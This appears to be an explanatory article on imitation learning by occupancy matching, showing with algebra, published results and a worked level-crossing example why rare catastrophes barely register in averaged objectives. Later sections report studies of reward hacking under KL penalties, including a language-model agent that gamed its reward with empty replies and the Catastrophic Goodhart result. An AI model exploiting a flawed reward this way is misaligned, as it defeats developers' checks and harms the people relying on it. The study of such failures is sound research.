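# Rare catastrophes in imitation learning by occupancy matching

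## How imitation by matching averages works

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine to do a task from examples of a demonstrator doing it. The demonstrator, which most papers call the "expert", may be a person but is often another program. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) lists robotics, driving, video games, healthcare and text generation among the uses. People usually choose imitation because showing a task is easier than scoring it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example. A driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from pedestrians, choice of lane and more. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they doubted that they could write down the right weights for "driving well".

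Many imitation methods train the learner until, averaged over many runs, it encounters the same situations as the demonstrator and takes the same actions in them. An event that happens once in many thousands of runs barely changes this average, however much damage the event does. How serious this weakness is depends on what the method averages and how close the match is.

### States, policies and occupancy

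Take a car on a three-lane highway. At every tenth of a second the car is in some *state*, say its lane, its speed and the gap to the car ahead. The driver picks an *action*, such as steering left. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One complete run of states and actions, here one trip, is a *trajectory*. A *cost function* c(s, a) puts a number on taking action a in state s: perhaps 0 for driving along normally, 1 for a tenth of a second on the grass, and 10,000 for hitting another car. (Some papers work with rewards instead. A reward is a cost with its sign flipped.)

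The *occupancy measure* of a policy π records how often, on average over trajectories, the policy is in each state taking each action. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write it as

ρ_π(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a | π)

where t counts time steps and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. For trips of a fixed length γ can simply be 1, and then the occupancy measure is a table of expected counts. If a driver spends 600 of a trip's 1,000 steps in the right lane on average, and holds the wheel straight in 590 of them, the entry for "right lane, straight" is 590. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, call the occupancy measure a policy's statistical "footprint". They also multiply it by 1 − γ so that the entries add up to 1, which changes the scale and nothing else.

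The full table is enormous for any realistic task, so older methods summarise it. A *feature* is a measured property of the state, such as "in the right lane" or "in collision", and φ(s) is the list of all k feature values in state s. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the average totals of those features over a trajectory:

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = Σ ρ_π(s, a) φ(s)

A Σ without a subscript sums over all state-action pairs. *Occupancy matching* means training a learner to bring its occupancy measure, or at least its feature expectations, close to the demonstrator's.

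Why would anyone expect that to be enough? The answer takes two lines of algebra. Write ρ_dem for the demonstrator's occupancy measure.

expected cost of π = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] = Σ ρ_π(s, a) · c(s, a)

expected cost of π − expected cost of the demonstrator = Σ (ρ_π(s, a) − ρ_dem(s, a)) · c(s, a)

Expected cost is linear in occupancy. If the two occupancy measures are equal, every bracket in the second line is zero, so the learner has exactly the demonstrator's expected cost under any cost function that depends only on the state and action at each step. This holds whether a collision costs 10,000 or ten billion, and it also holds for costs that nobody has thought of.

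### Apprenticeship learning on a simulated highway

Abbeel and Ng turned this into an algorithm. They assume that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), with weights w that the learner never sees. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The total reward that a policy can expect is then w · μ(π). If the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, it follows that

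|w · μ(π) − w · μ_dem| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_dem‖ ≤ ε

for every w that the assumption allows. Nobody has to find the true weights. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Start from an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
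4. Otherwise use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to collect reward) to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

The loop outputs a collection of policies. A designer can look through them and pick one, or a program can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities chosen so that the averages are close to the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a number of rounds on the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)).

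The bound on the weights fixes the units of ε. Suppose a collision has a true penalty of 10,000 and a step in the wrong lane has a penalty of 1. Satisfying the bound means dividing all the weights by about 10,000, so an error of ε after the division is an error of about 10,000ε before it. An inexact match can therefore meet the guarantee and still produce a dangerous driver, because the guarantee holds in units where the worst outcome counts as roughly 1.

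All of this also supposes that μ_dem is known. In practice it comes from a finite number m of demonstrations, and Abbeel and Ng show that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations suffice for the guarantee to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. With 15 features and δ = 0.05, an error of a tenth of the largest possible total takes about 19,000 demonstrations. An error of a hundredth takes about 1.9 million. These are sufficient numbers, and their own experiments got by with far fewer. In one test the learner moved around a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions of which a few held rewards. A handful of demonstrations brought it close to the demonstrator's score. A rival that copied the demonstrator's action in cells it had seen, and moved at random elsewhere, needed many more.

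Their second experiment is the one relevant to catastrophes. The simulated car travels at 25 metres per second (56 mph), faster than all other traffic. It can steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side, and because its speed is fixed, leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. Five of the 15 features describe the car's position across the road, and ten describe the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. A distance of zero is a collision, so collision is explicitly one of the features to match. One of the two authors demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each at ten samples a second, giving 1,200 samples per style. After the algorithm had run for 30 rounds, they chose a policy by inspection. The table gives the fraction of time steps spent in collision and in the right lane, and the weight on collision in the reward that produced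 the chosen policy.

| Style | Collision, demonstrator | Collision, learner | Weight on collision | Right lane, demonstrator | Right lane, learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions first, then prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 | 0.5983 | 0.6041 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | +0.2340 | 0.4700 | 0.5759 |
| Right lane, swerving off-road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 | 0.7058 | 0.7447 |
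| Off-road on the right, returning to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | +0.1079 | 0.2908 | 0.2666 |
| Middle lane, ignoring all other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | +0.0094 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

The learner picked up each driving style, including the crashes. Matching does not assume that collisions are bad, so when the demonstrator rammed other cars, the algorithm assigned a positive reward to ramming them. The weights are also poor estimates of harm. For the nice driver, the penalty for a step in collision is only about two and a half times the bonus for a step in the right lane (0.0767 against 0.0318), which greatly understates how bad a crash is. Abbeel and Ng warn that their theory guarantees nothing about any particular set of weights, which serve as a means of producing a matching policy.

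The 0.0001 in the top row means one sample in 10,000. At ten samples a second, that is a tenth of a second of contact in roughly 17 minutes of driving at 56 mph. The demonstrator's 0.0000 comes from two minutes of driving, or 1,200 samples, so the smallest possible frequency above zero is 0.0008. The result is an excellent match by the experiment's standard, but two minutes of demonstration are too few to establish whether the imitator drives well.

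### Playing against the worst weights

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) points out that, under Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, a learner that matches a bad driver is neither much better nor much worse than that driver. Designers usually know which features are good and which are bad, and Syed and Schapire use this knowledge to address the problem. They define every feature so that more of it is better ("not in collision" instead of "in collision"). The true weights are then all zero or positive, and they add up to 1.

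Syed and Schapire set the problem up as a game. One player picks a policy, or a random mix ψ of policies. An imagined opponent then picks the weights that make the learner look worst beside the demonstrator:

v = max over ψ of min over w of [ w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_dem ]

Since the weights add up to 1, the opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner lags furthest behind. The learner's best reply is a policy that lags on no feature and, if possible, leads on all of them. Syed and Schapire prove that v is never negative, so the solution is at least as good as the demonstrator under any weights the assumption allows, and strictly better when v is positive.

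Their algorithm keeps one weight per feature. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights, compares that policy's feature expectations with the demonstrator's, and shrinks the weights of the features on which the policy did well, so the features on which it did worse make up more of the reward in the next round. At the end, it mixes the policies from all rounds equally. With k features, the number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

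A test of the game-playing learner used a similar highway with three features: collisions, leaving the road, and speed. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions, averaging 1.1 per second. Abbeel and Ng's matching algorithm reproduced that rate, while the game-playing learner drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit things, averaging 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second. The matching algorithm reproduced both rates exactly. The game-playing learner drove at medium speed, had no collisions, and never left the road. It did the same when it had no demonstrator.

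Knowing the sign of a feature therefore helps a good deal, but it has limits. If a designer is unsure of a sign, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative, which forces v to zero and turns the method back into plain mimicry. The opponent's weights are also subject to the same kind of bound as before, so a shortfall of 0.0001 on collisions counts exactly as much as the same shortfall on speed. The game protects against getting the ranking of features wrong, up to the point where one feature takes all the weight, but it contains no information about how much worse a crash is than a slow trip.

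### Behaviour cloning and GAIL

Feature expectations cover only the listed features. Ho and Ermon object that if the demonstrator's real cost is not some combination of those features, a learner can do well on all of them without behaving like the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee partly addresses this, since it weakens in proportion to the largest error in how the features represent the reward. The obvious alternatives are to copy actions directly or to match the entire occupancy measure.

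*Behaviour cloning* copies actions by ordinary supervised learning, with the demonstrated states as inputs and the demonstrator's actions as the right answers. In the usual form, training minimises the average of −log π(a | s) over the demonstrated pairs. It needs no simulator and no driving by the learner, so the training data never contain the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. A car that drifts slightly towards the verge is soon in a position no demonstrator was ever in, where its next action is a guess, and the errors compound. *Physical AI*, a survey from October 2026, still raises this concern, giving the example of a robot with a slightly misaligned grasp, and concludes that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy runs.

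Full occupancy matching avoids the problem in principle, because states that the learner drifts into show up in its occupancy measure as a mismatch. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a cost function that explains the demonstrator's behavior. Ho and Ermon prove that if the search may use any cost function, training on the result reproduces the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly. They also explain why exact matching shouldn't be used with real data. A finite set of demonstrations leaves nearly all state-action pairs in a large environment with zero occupancy, so an exact match would bar the learner from every pair that the demonstrations happened to miss.

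Their practical version is *generative adversarial imitation learning*, or GAIL. It replaces the exact match with a classifier D(s, a), a neural network whose output between 0 and 1 is high for pairs typical of the learner and low for pairs typical of the demonstrator. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust the classifier to separate the learner's pairs from the demonstrator's, by increasing the average of log D over the learner's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the demonstrator's.
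3. Treat log D(s, a) as a cost and improve the policy against it by reinforcement learning, with a limit on how far the policy may move in one step.

Many later papers label the classes the opposite way, so that D is high for the demonstrator, but the method is the same. With unlimited data, the best classifier is D = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_dem). When the two occupancy measures are equal, it outputs ½ everywhere and there is nothing left to learn. Ho and Ermon show that the procedure minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures. This divergence is a standard gauge of how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only when they are equal.

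When the learner crashes in a way the demonstrator never does, the best classifier gives that state-action pair D = 1, so the cost is log 1 = 0. An ordinary, well-matched step costs log ½, or about −0.69. A step into a wall therefore costs about 0.69 more than a normal step, and so does a step onto a harmless patch of road that the demonstrator never used. The penalty depends only on how much the step differs from the demonstrator's behavior, regardless of the damage it causes.

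GAIL did very well on ordinary measures. Ho and Ermon compared it with behaviour cloning and with neural-network versions of the two apprenticeship methods on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a running humanoid whose demonstrator scored about 9,575, behaviour cloning reached 1,397 from 80 demonstrations and 5,661 from 240, while GAIL scored above 10,000 with either. The one clear exception was a simple reaching task, where, with four demonstrations, GAIL scored −67, behaviour cloning −11 and the demonstrator −4. A drawback of GAIL is that it needs about as much simulator time as it took to train the demonstrator from the true reward.

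These scores are means over 50 trajectories (for the simplest tasks, over 50 for each of several trained policies), which is far too few to catch a fall that happens once in ten thousand runs. Two methods can also have similar means but very different spreads across those 50 trajectories. For a two-legged walker with four demonstrations, the version of Syed and Schapire's method averaged 4,946 with a standard deviation of 66, while GAIL averaged 4,878 with a standard deviation of 2,848.

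### How current methods match occupancy

Much of the later work fixes problems in GAIL's training without changing its objective. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe a method that caps the reward, which otherwise has no upper limit for steps that closely resemble the demonstrator's and can become very large when the classifier is overconfident. Another method in their survey replaces the classifier with a diffusion model, a network trained to restore corrupted demonstrations, and rewards the learner for steps that the network restores well. A third trains its classifier once and then freezes it, so the classifier and policy are no longer trained against each other.

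Other versions measure distance differently. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents the adversarial methods as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in which the reward for a step is log(ρ_dem / ρ_π). The penalty for a pair that the demonstrator never visits is then unlimited instead of capped at 0.69, even if the pair is harmless.

Zhu and colleagues survey methods built on *optimal transport*, which measures the least work needed to reshape one occupancy measure into the other, as if both were piles of sand. Work here is the amount moved times the distance moved. This measure still gives a useful signal when the learner and demonstrator have almost no states in common, as often happens early in training, when GAIL's classifier separates them perfectly and the policy gets almost no gradient. The designer chooses the distance between states, and could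 in principle place wrecked cars very far from intact ones, so that a rare crash would count for its frequency times that large distance. But someone has to know that wrecks matter and supply the distance, because the demonstrations do not contain it.

Some recent methods drop the classifier. *SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) learns from recorded demonstrations an estimate of how often the demonstrator visits each state-action pair, and uses that estimate as the reward. It lowers the reward for states and actions slightly off the demonstrated path, because neural networks tend to overestimate the reward for those missing from their training data. Since the reward depends on frequency, an emergency stop that the demonstrator made only once would presumably receive little reward, even if it was the demonstrator's most important action.

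### What an exact match secures

If the catastrophe is a feature, the learner matches its average like that of any other feature, and this worked on the simulated highway for collision rates between 5 and 13 per cent. If the event can happen at most once per trip, say because it ends the trip, its undiscounted feature expectation is its probability, so a learner that matches it exactly is as likely to crash as the demonstrator. Nobody has to decide beforehand how heavily to penalize a crash. For a task where people already accept the demonstrator's level of risk, matching that level is arguably the right target.

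Ho and Ermon rely on an older theorem about policies that depend only on the current state. Under it, each occupancy measure ρ belongs to just one such policy, π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′), where the sum runs over all actions a′. The theorem does not determine what the policy does in states that are never reached. If a learner of this kind exactly matches the demonstrator's whole occupancy measure, it behaves, for practical purposes, like the demonstrator, with good trips and disasters just as often.

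Matching feature expectations, even exactly, does not guarantee a match in the tail of the cost distribution, which is usually measured by *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. CVaR at level α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of trajectories. (In papers that use confidence levels, "0.9 confidence" means α = 0.1.) Suppose each time step in contact with another car costs 1. A demonstrator who brushes a mirror for one step on every trip has an average cost of 1 and a CVaR of 1 at every level. A learner that mixes two policies, avoiding contact on 99 trips in 100 and scraping another car for 100 steps on the remaining one, also has an average cost of 1. Its CVaR is 10 at α = 0.1, because the worst ten trips in a hundred have a total cost of 100, and 100 at α = 0.01. Both drivers have the same average contact time, so a training loss that only matches this average does not favor the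 demonstrator's behavior over the learner's unless a term for the tail is added.

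## A worked example: a driver who runs a closed level crossing once in a thousand trips

The mirror-brushing driver and its imitator had exactly the same average contact time. Real training stops at an approximate match, so it also matters which errors remain. A simple calculation for two imaginary learners shows how much.

Both learners drive the same route in trips of 100 time steps. The route includes a level crossing, where a railway runs across the road, and the demonstrator never drives onto it while the barriers are down. Learner A behaves like the demonstrator except that on 1 trip in 1,000 it drives onto the closed crossing for one step, at a cost of 1,000,000. Learner B never does this. Its fault is that it spends 51% of its steps in the faster of two speed bands, compared with the demonstrator's 50%. Each extra step in the faster band costs 1, say in fuel and mild discomfort.

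extra cost of A = 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 per trip

extra cost of B = 100 × (0.51 − 0.50) × 1 = 1 per trip

Learner A is invented, but the event is realistic. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports a driver's account of Tesla's driving software failing to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly driving into a train. One account can't show how often this happens or whether imitation contributed.

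### How close each learner looks

It helps to divide the occupancy measure by the trip length, so that its entries add up to 1. Learner A then has an entry of 0.001/100 = 0.00001 for driving on a closed crossing, and spreads the rest of its time in the demonstrator's proportions. Learner B has 0.51 in the faster band and 0.49 in the slower one, against 0.50 and 0.50. Write p for a learner's entries and q for the demonstrator's, and use natural logarithms. The common measures of distance are:

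- total variation: ½ Σ |p − q|, the share of time that has to move for the two to agree
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from demonstrator to learner: Σ q log(q/p)
- KL divergence from learner to demonstrator: Σ p log(p/q)
- Jensen–Shannon divergence: the average of the KL divergences from p and from q to their midpoint, (p + q)/2
- squared Hellinger distance: 1 − Σ √(pq)

| Measure | A (extra cost 1,000) | B (extra cost 1) | B's distance divided by A's |
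|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| KL, demonstrator to learner | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 20 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0000035 | 0.00005 | 14 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.000005 | 0.00005 | 10 |
| KL, learner to demonstrator, with q at least 0.0000001 | 0.000036 | 0.0002 | 5.5 |
| KL, learner to demonstrator, exact | infinite | 0.0002 | 0 |

Under total variation, A is 1,000 times closer to the demonstrator than B, although A's extra cost is 1,000 times higher. The next three measures keep this order but narrow the gap, because they grow with the square of a small shift between two common entries, such as B's speed bands, but in proportion to the mass on a new entry, such as A's crossing.

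The order would reverse if B used the faster band on 50.2% of steps. B's Jensen–Shannon divergence would then be 0.000002, and A would be the worse match. But a real learner differs from its demonstrator in many harmless ways at once, and a shift of only one percentage point in how often it drives fast would be an excellent result.

The choice of method determines the measure. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) shows that behaviour cloning minimises the KL divergence from demonstrator to learner. DAgger, in which the demonstrator labels the states the learner visits, minimises an upper bound on total variation. GAIL uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and several later adversarial methods use the KL divergence from learner to demonstrator, according to *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024).

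The direction of the KL divergence determines which errors carry an infinite penalty. KL from demonstrator to learner is infinite if the learner never does something the demonstrator does, but increases only a little if the learner does things the demonstrator doesn't. Ke and colleagues give a small example in which this leads to a bad policy. Their demonstrator picks action a half the time, action b the other half, and never c. The learner has three policies to choose from: always a, always b, or a and b with a small probability each and c the rest of the time. Minimising KL from demonstrator to learner selects the third policy, because each of the others omits one of the demonstrator's actions. Minimising Jensen–Shannon also selected it in their main comparison. Only minimising KL from learner to demonstrator selected a policy that never takes action c.

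### Why the infinite penalty disappears in practice

In theory, a divergence measure can rule out a learner like A. The demonstrator's entry for the closed crossing is 0 and A's is 0.00001, so A's divergence includes the logarithm of 0.00001/0, which is infinite. Any learner with a finite divergence therefore never runs the crossing.

Nobody has the demonstrator's true occupancy measure, so a program estimates it from demonstrations, and a finite set of demonstrations isn't enough to tell "never" from "very rarely". Ke and colleagues point out that without assumptions about the two distributions, the only safe upper bound that finite data supports is infinity, which is useless as a training signal. In practice, the programmer therefore gives unseen events some small probability or clips the ratio. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats such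 clipping as a separate source of error in training language models.

Suppose the estimate has a floor of 0.0000001, equivalent to one run of the closed crossing in 100,000 trips. Then

KL(A to estimate) = 0.00001 · log(0.00001 / 0.0000001) + 0.99999 · log(0.99999 / 0.9999999)
≈ 0.000046 − 0.000010 = 0.000036

and A is again closer than B, by a factor of about 5.5. Lowering the floor helps very slowly, because the penalty grows with its logarithm. For A to come out further away than B, the estimate would have to put the event below about one step in 130 trillion.

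In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) state as a proposition that a learner and the true demonstrator can both be within any small KL divergence of an estimated demonstrator, while the divergence from the learner to the true demonstrator is infinite. In this example, the divergence is 0.000036 from the learner to the estimate, 0.0000001 from the true demonstrator to the estimate, and infinite from the learner to the true demonstrator. They argue that a good estimate can't avoid this, because a careful predictor doesn't know enough about unfamiliar situations to rule out actions the demonstrator would never take, and so has to leave some probability on them.

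Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with a language model. Their agent played a teacher in a text conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its KL divergence from the base model (the language model it started from) was limited to 10 over a whole conversation. Most of that divergence came from switching to empty replies. A divergence of 10 corresponds to an event with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. The agent therefore probably diverged from the people whose text the model had learned to predict by much more than 10, even though it stayed within the limit relative to the model.

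Cohen and colleagues prove that when a total variation limit constrains a reward-maximising agent, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even when the demonstrator's policy is known exactly. If a driving program were also rewarded for punctuality, it could use the entire permitted deviation to run the closed crossing more often, so this example is not an argument for total variation.

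### A small KL divergence and a very large average cost

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of what happened to learner A. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to score well on a reward learned from human ratings, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the original model. The developers hope that keeping the divergence small will limit the harm from errors in the reward.

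Whether that hope is justified depends on the tail of the distribution. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally, if e^(sx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every s > 0. Kwa and colleagues show that for any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite average, there is another distribution P whose KL divergence from Q is as small as you like and whose average is as large as you like. Their proof is about rewards, but it works equally well for costs:

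1. Choose the increase in average cost to aim for, c, and a threshold t larger than c.
2. Scale up the part of Q beyond t until its total probability is c/t, and scale down the rest evenly.
3. The average rises by roughly c or more, because a probability of c/t now sits on costs above t.
4. The KL divergence is about (c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(X > t) ), where P(X > t) is the chance under Q. Raise t. The factor c/t shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so the divergence goes to zero.

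Suppose the cost X of a trip satisfies P(X > t) = 1/t³, and we change this distribution to raise the average cost by at least 1,000. With t at one million, 1 trip in 1,000 now has a cost above a million, much as with learner A, and the divergence from the original distribution is about 0.034. With t at one billion, only 1 trip in a million has a cost above a billion, and the divergence is 0.000047. The average cost rises by at least 1,000 in both cases.

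With an exponential tail, P(X > t) = e^(−t), the logarithm grows linearly with t, so the divergence stays near c however high the threshold is. Kwa and colleagues prove that for light-tailed distributions in general, bounding the KL divergence also bounds the average, and the difference in averages goes to zero as the divergence does.

Strictly speaking, the level crossing is on the safe side of this line, because its cost can't exceed 1,000,000 and a capped cost is never heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues say the same of language models, which have finitely many possible outputs. But they count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve describes it well over its range. A small enough divergence would force learner A's extra cost down, but with a cap of 1,000,000, the divergence would have to be very small.

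The theorem shows only that such distributions exist. Training pushes an RLHF policy towards them because it maximises the flawed reward. An imitation learner isn't pushed towards them and would have to end up there through ordinary error, after which its training loss would do little to correct it. Kwa and colleagues also didn't find the catastrophe in practice. Neither of the two reward models they examined gave clear evidence of a heavy tail. The best input from an adversarial search, used 1% of the time, would have added about 0.026 to the average reward at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for so large a divergence. They didn't measure the harm from accidents, so these results give little reassurance about driving.

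They warn against capping the values as a fix. A stock-trading program trained on clipped profits, for example, has no incentive to account for huge losses. Rescaling every driving feature to lie between 0 and 1 has a similar effect unless the weights restore the lost magnitude.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, χ² = Σ p²/q − 1, which penalizes large ratios more heavily than KL does. If the learner visits a pair 100 times as often as the demonstrator, KL weights those visits by log 100, or 4.6, and chi-squared weights them by 100. With the same floor of 0.0000001, A has a chi-squared divergence of 0.00098 and B has one of 0.0004, so A is now the worse match. But raising the floor to 0.000001 reduces A's value to 0.00008, well below B's.

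Chi-squared also bounds the difference in average cost per step, which is at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the cost under the reference policy. With the lower floor, that standard deviation is about 316, so the bound is 0.031 × 316 = 9.9 per step, or 990 per trip, which is almost all of A's true extra cost. The bound works because the standard deviation includes the cost of a catastrophe, which no divergence includes by itself. But the bound also depends on the floor, because the real demonstrator never runs the crossing, and Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee applies only when the learner stays out of states and actions that the reference policy never visits.

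In five simulated settings, including traffic control and insulin dosing, chi-squared usually did as well as KL or better. The comparison used average reward, so it does not establish much about events as rare as 1 in 1,000 trips.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extend the idea to Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²). In their example of how KL fails, a procedure draws n numbers from a certain heavy-tailed distribution. It returns the largest with a probability proportional to 1/log n, and otherwise returns one at random. As n grows, the KL-based measure of how much the choice depends on the numbers stays bounded, while the average value returned grows without limit. A bound on the Rényi divergence keeps this average finite, provided the tail shrinks at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for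 some θ > 0. This condition covers many heavy tails, but not power laws such as 1/t³.

### Scale

Learner A's good score has a simple cause: the loss counts time, and a catastrophe takes very little of it. For trips of 100 steps with costs between 0 and 1,000,000,

extra cost per trip ≤ 100 × 1,000,000 × total variation

For A this holds with equality. To guarantee an extra cost below 1 per trip, the total variation must be below 0.00000001, or one step in a hundred million. B's harmless fault alone contributes a million times that much. A developer who knows only that the total variation is 0.01 can't rule out that the car runs the closed crossing on every trip. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee has the same weakness.

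Comparing whole trips instead of single steps gives the catastrophe more weight. A runs the crossing on one trip in 1,000, so its total variation over trips is 0.001, a hundred times its value over steps. Ke and colleagues prove that a divergence between trajectories is always at least as large as the matching divergence between occupancy measures. But B's total variation rises too. If B's speed at each step were independent of its speed at the others, its total variation over trips would be about 0.08, and A would still be the closer match by a factor of 80.

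With suitable distances, optimal transport gets the scale right. If "on the closed crossing" is 1,000,000 away from "waiting at the barrier", and neighbouring speed bands are 1 apart, then A is 10 away from the demonstrator and B is 0.01 away, which is the right ratio. Physical distance, which Zhu and colleagues mention as a natural choice for robots and navigation, would be a poor choice here because a car on the tracks is only a few metres from a car that has stopped safely.

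### Sampling

So far the calculations have assumed that A's true occupancy measure is known. In practice a developer runs the learner for a number of trips and counts. With 250 trips, the chance of seeing no run at all is

0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

so 78% of such tests contain no trace of the fault. No choice of divergence helps with those, because every one of them takes the same zero as input. B's fault is far easier to find. 250 trips contain 25,000 steps, and if the steps were independent, the measured share of fast driving would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, against an error of 1 point. (Speed persists from one step to the next, so the real standard error would be larger.)

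It would take 2,995 clean trips to be 95% confident that a learner runs the crossing less often than once in 1,000 trips, because 2,995 is the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is below 0.05. It would take about 3 million clean trips to be equally confident that the rate is below once in a million trips, the rate that would keep the extra cost below 1.

The demonstrations have the same problem. If a demonstrator makes 250 trips without running the crossing, the data are compatible, at the same level of confidence, with a demonstrator who runs it on 1.2% of trips, which is 12 times A's rate. The data are therefore not enough to establish that the demonstrator is safer than A.

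More data solves the sampling problem but not the scale problem. With infinitely many trips, a developer would know that A's total variation was exactly 0.00001, and A would still look like an excellent match.

### Aggregation

Two drivers can also have exactly the same feature averages when only one of them is dangerous. Suppose that driver C looks away from the road on 1 step in 100 and approaches the crossing too fast on 1 step in 100, but never does both at once. Driver D does each just as often, but always at the same moment, and only the combination is dangerous. If the features are "looking away" and "too fast", both drivers average 1 step of each per trip, so a method that matches feature expectations can't tell them apart.

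A full occupancy measure can distinguish C from D because it has a separate entry for steps that are too fast with nobody looking, which is 0 for C and 0.01 for D. In this example, aggregation matters only because the features are coarser than the state.

Policies with the same occupancy measure can also differ in risk when they have memory, meaning that their actions depend on something the recorded state leaves out. Imagine a route with two traffic lights, where the state records the car's position but not the driver's earlier actions. One driver tosses a coin before each trip to decide which of the two lights to run. Another tosses a coin to decide whether to run both or neither. Both drivers run each light on half of all trips, so their occupancy measures are identical. The first driver commits exactly one offence on every trip, while the second commits two on half the trips and none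 on the rest. Both average one offence per trip, but the second driver commits twice as many as the first on the worst half of trips. Abbeel and Ng's random mixture of policies has memory in this sense.

Zhu and colleagues use "bag of states" to mean a record of which states occurred, but not in what order. An occupancy measure pools the bags from all the trips, so it also omits which trip each state came from.

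*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows how large this effect can be. Every policy has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy measure, so most methods consider only memoryless policies. For the both-or-neither driver, the counterpart tosses a separate coin at each light and commits exactly one offence on half its trips, which the original never does. Lazzati and Metelli measure such differences by the Wasserstein distance, the optimal-transport distance between two distributions of totals, which is 0.5 here. They construct a three-step task, with rewards of at most 1 per step, in which every memoryless policy misses the demonstrator's distribution by at least that much. They therefore let the policy also depend on the reward accumulated so far. Some policy of this kind always reproduces the demonstrator's distribution of totals exactly,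 but finding it requires knowing the reward. If the match is only approximate, the scale problem returns, because a Wasserstein error of ε allows a CVaR error of ε/α, which is 1,000ε at α = 0.001.

Aggregation can't distort expected cost when costs add up step by step and the occupancy measure covers the full state. If both policies also choose actions from the current state alone, aggregation can't hide bad trips either. Learner A meets all these conditions, so aggregation doesn't explain its good score.

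### Giving the crossing a large weight

An obvious response is to multiply the catastrophic feature by a large number. Ke and colleagues suggest something similar. A designer who already knows that the demonstrator avoids obstacles can add a penalty for hitting them, instead of estimating a penalty for everything the demonstrator avoids.

Weighting solves the scale problem. Without weights, A is off by 0.001 crossing steps per trip and B by 1 speed step. With a weight of 1,000,000 on the crossing, the errors become 1,000 and 1, which equal the extra costs. Any weight above 1,000 ranks the two learners correctly, so the weight doesn't need to be accurate. A designer who knows only that hitting a train is between ten thousand and a billion times worse than driving slightly too fast knows enough to prefer B.

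The weight has to be much more accurate when safety competes with something else. At a weight of a billion, a learner that runs the crossing once in a million trips receives a penalty of 1,000 per trip. That is more than it could receive for being in the wrong speed band at all 100 steps, so the policy with the lowest penalty may be to stay parked. The designer also has to know which feature to weight, and the data have to record it. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly object that adding constraints to reinforcement learning replaces the difficulty of designing a reward with the difficulty of choosing constraints and weights.

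Changing the weights does not solve the aggregation problem. Drivers C and D have the same average for "looking away" and the same average for "too fast", so they get the same total under any pair of weights. To tell them apart, someone has to think to add a feature for looking away while going too fast.

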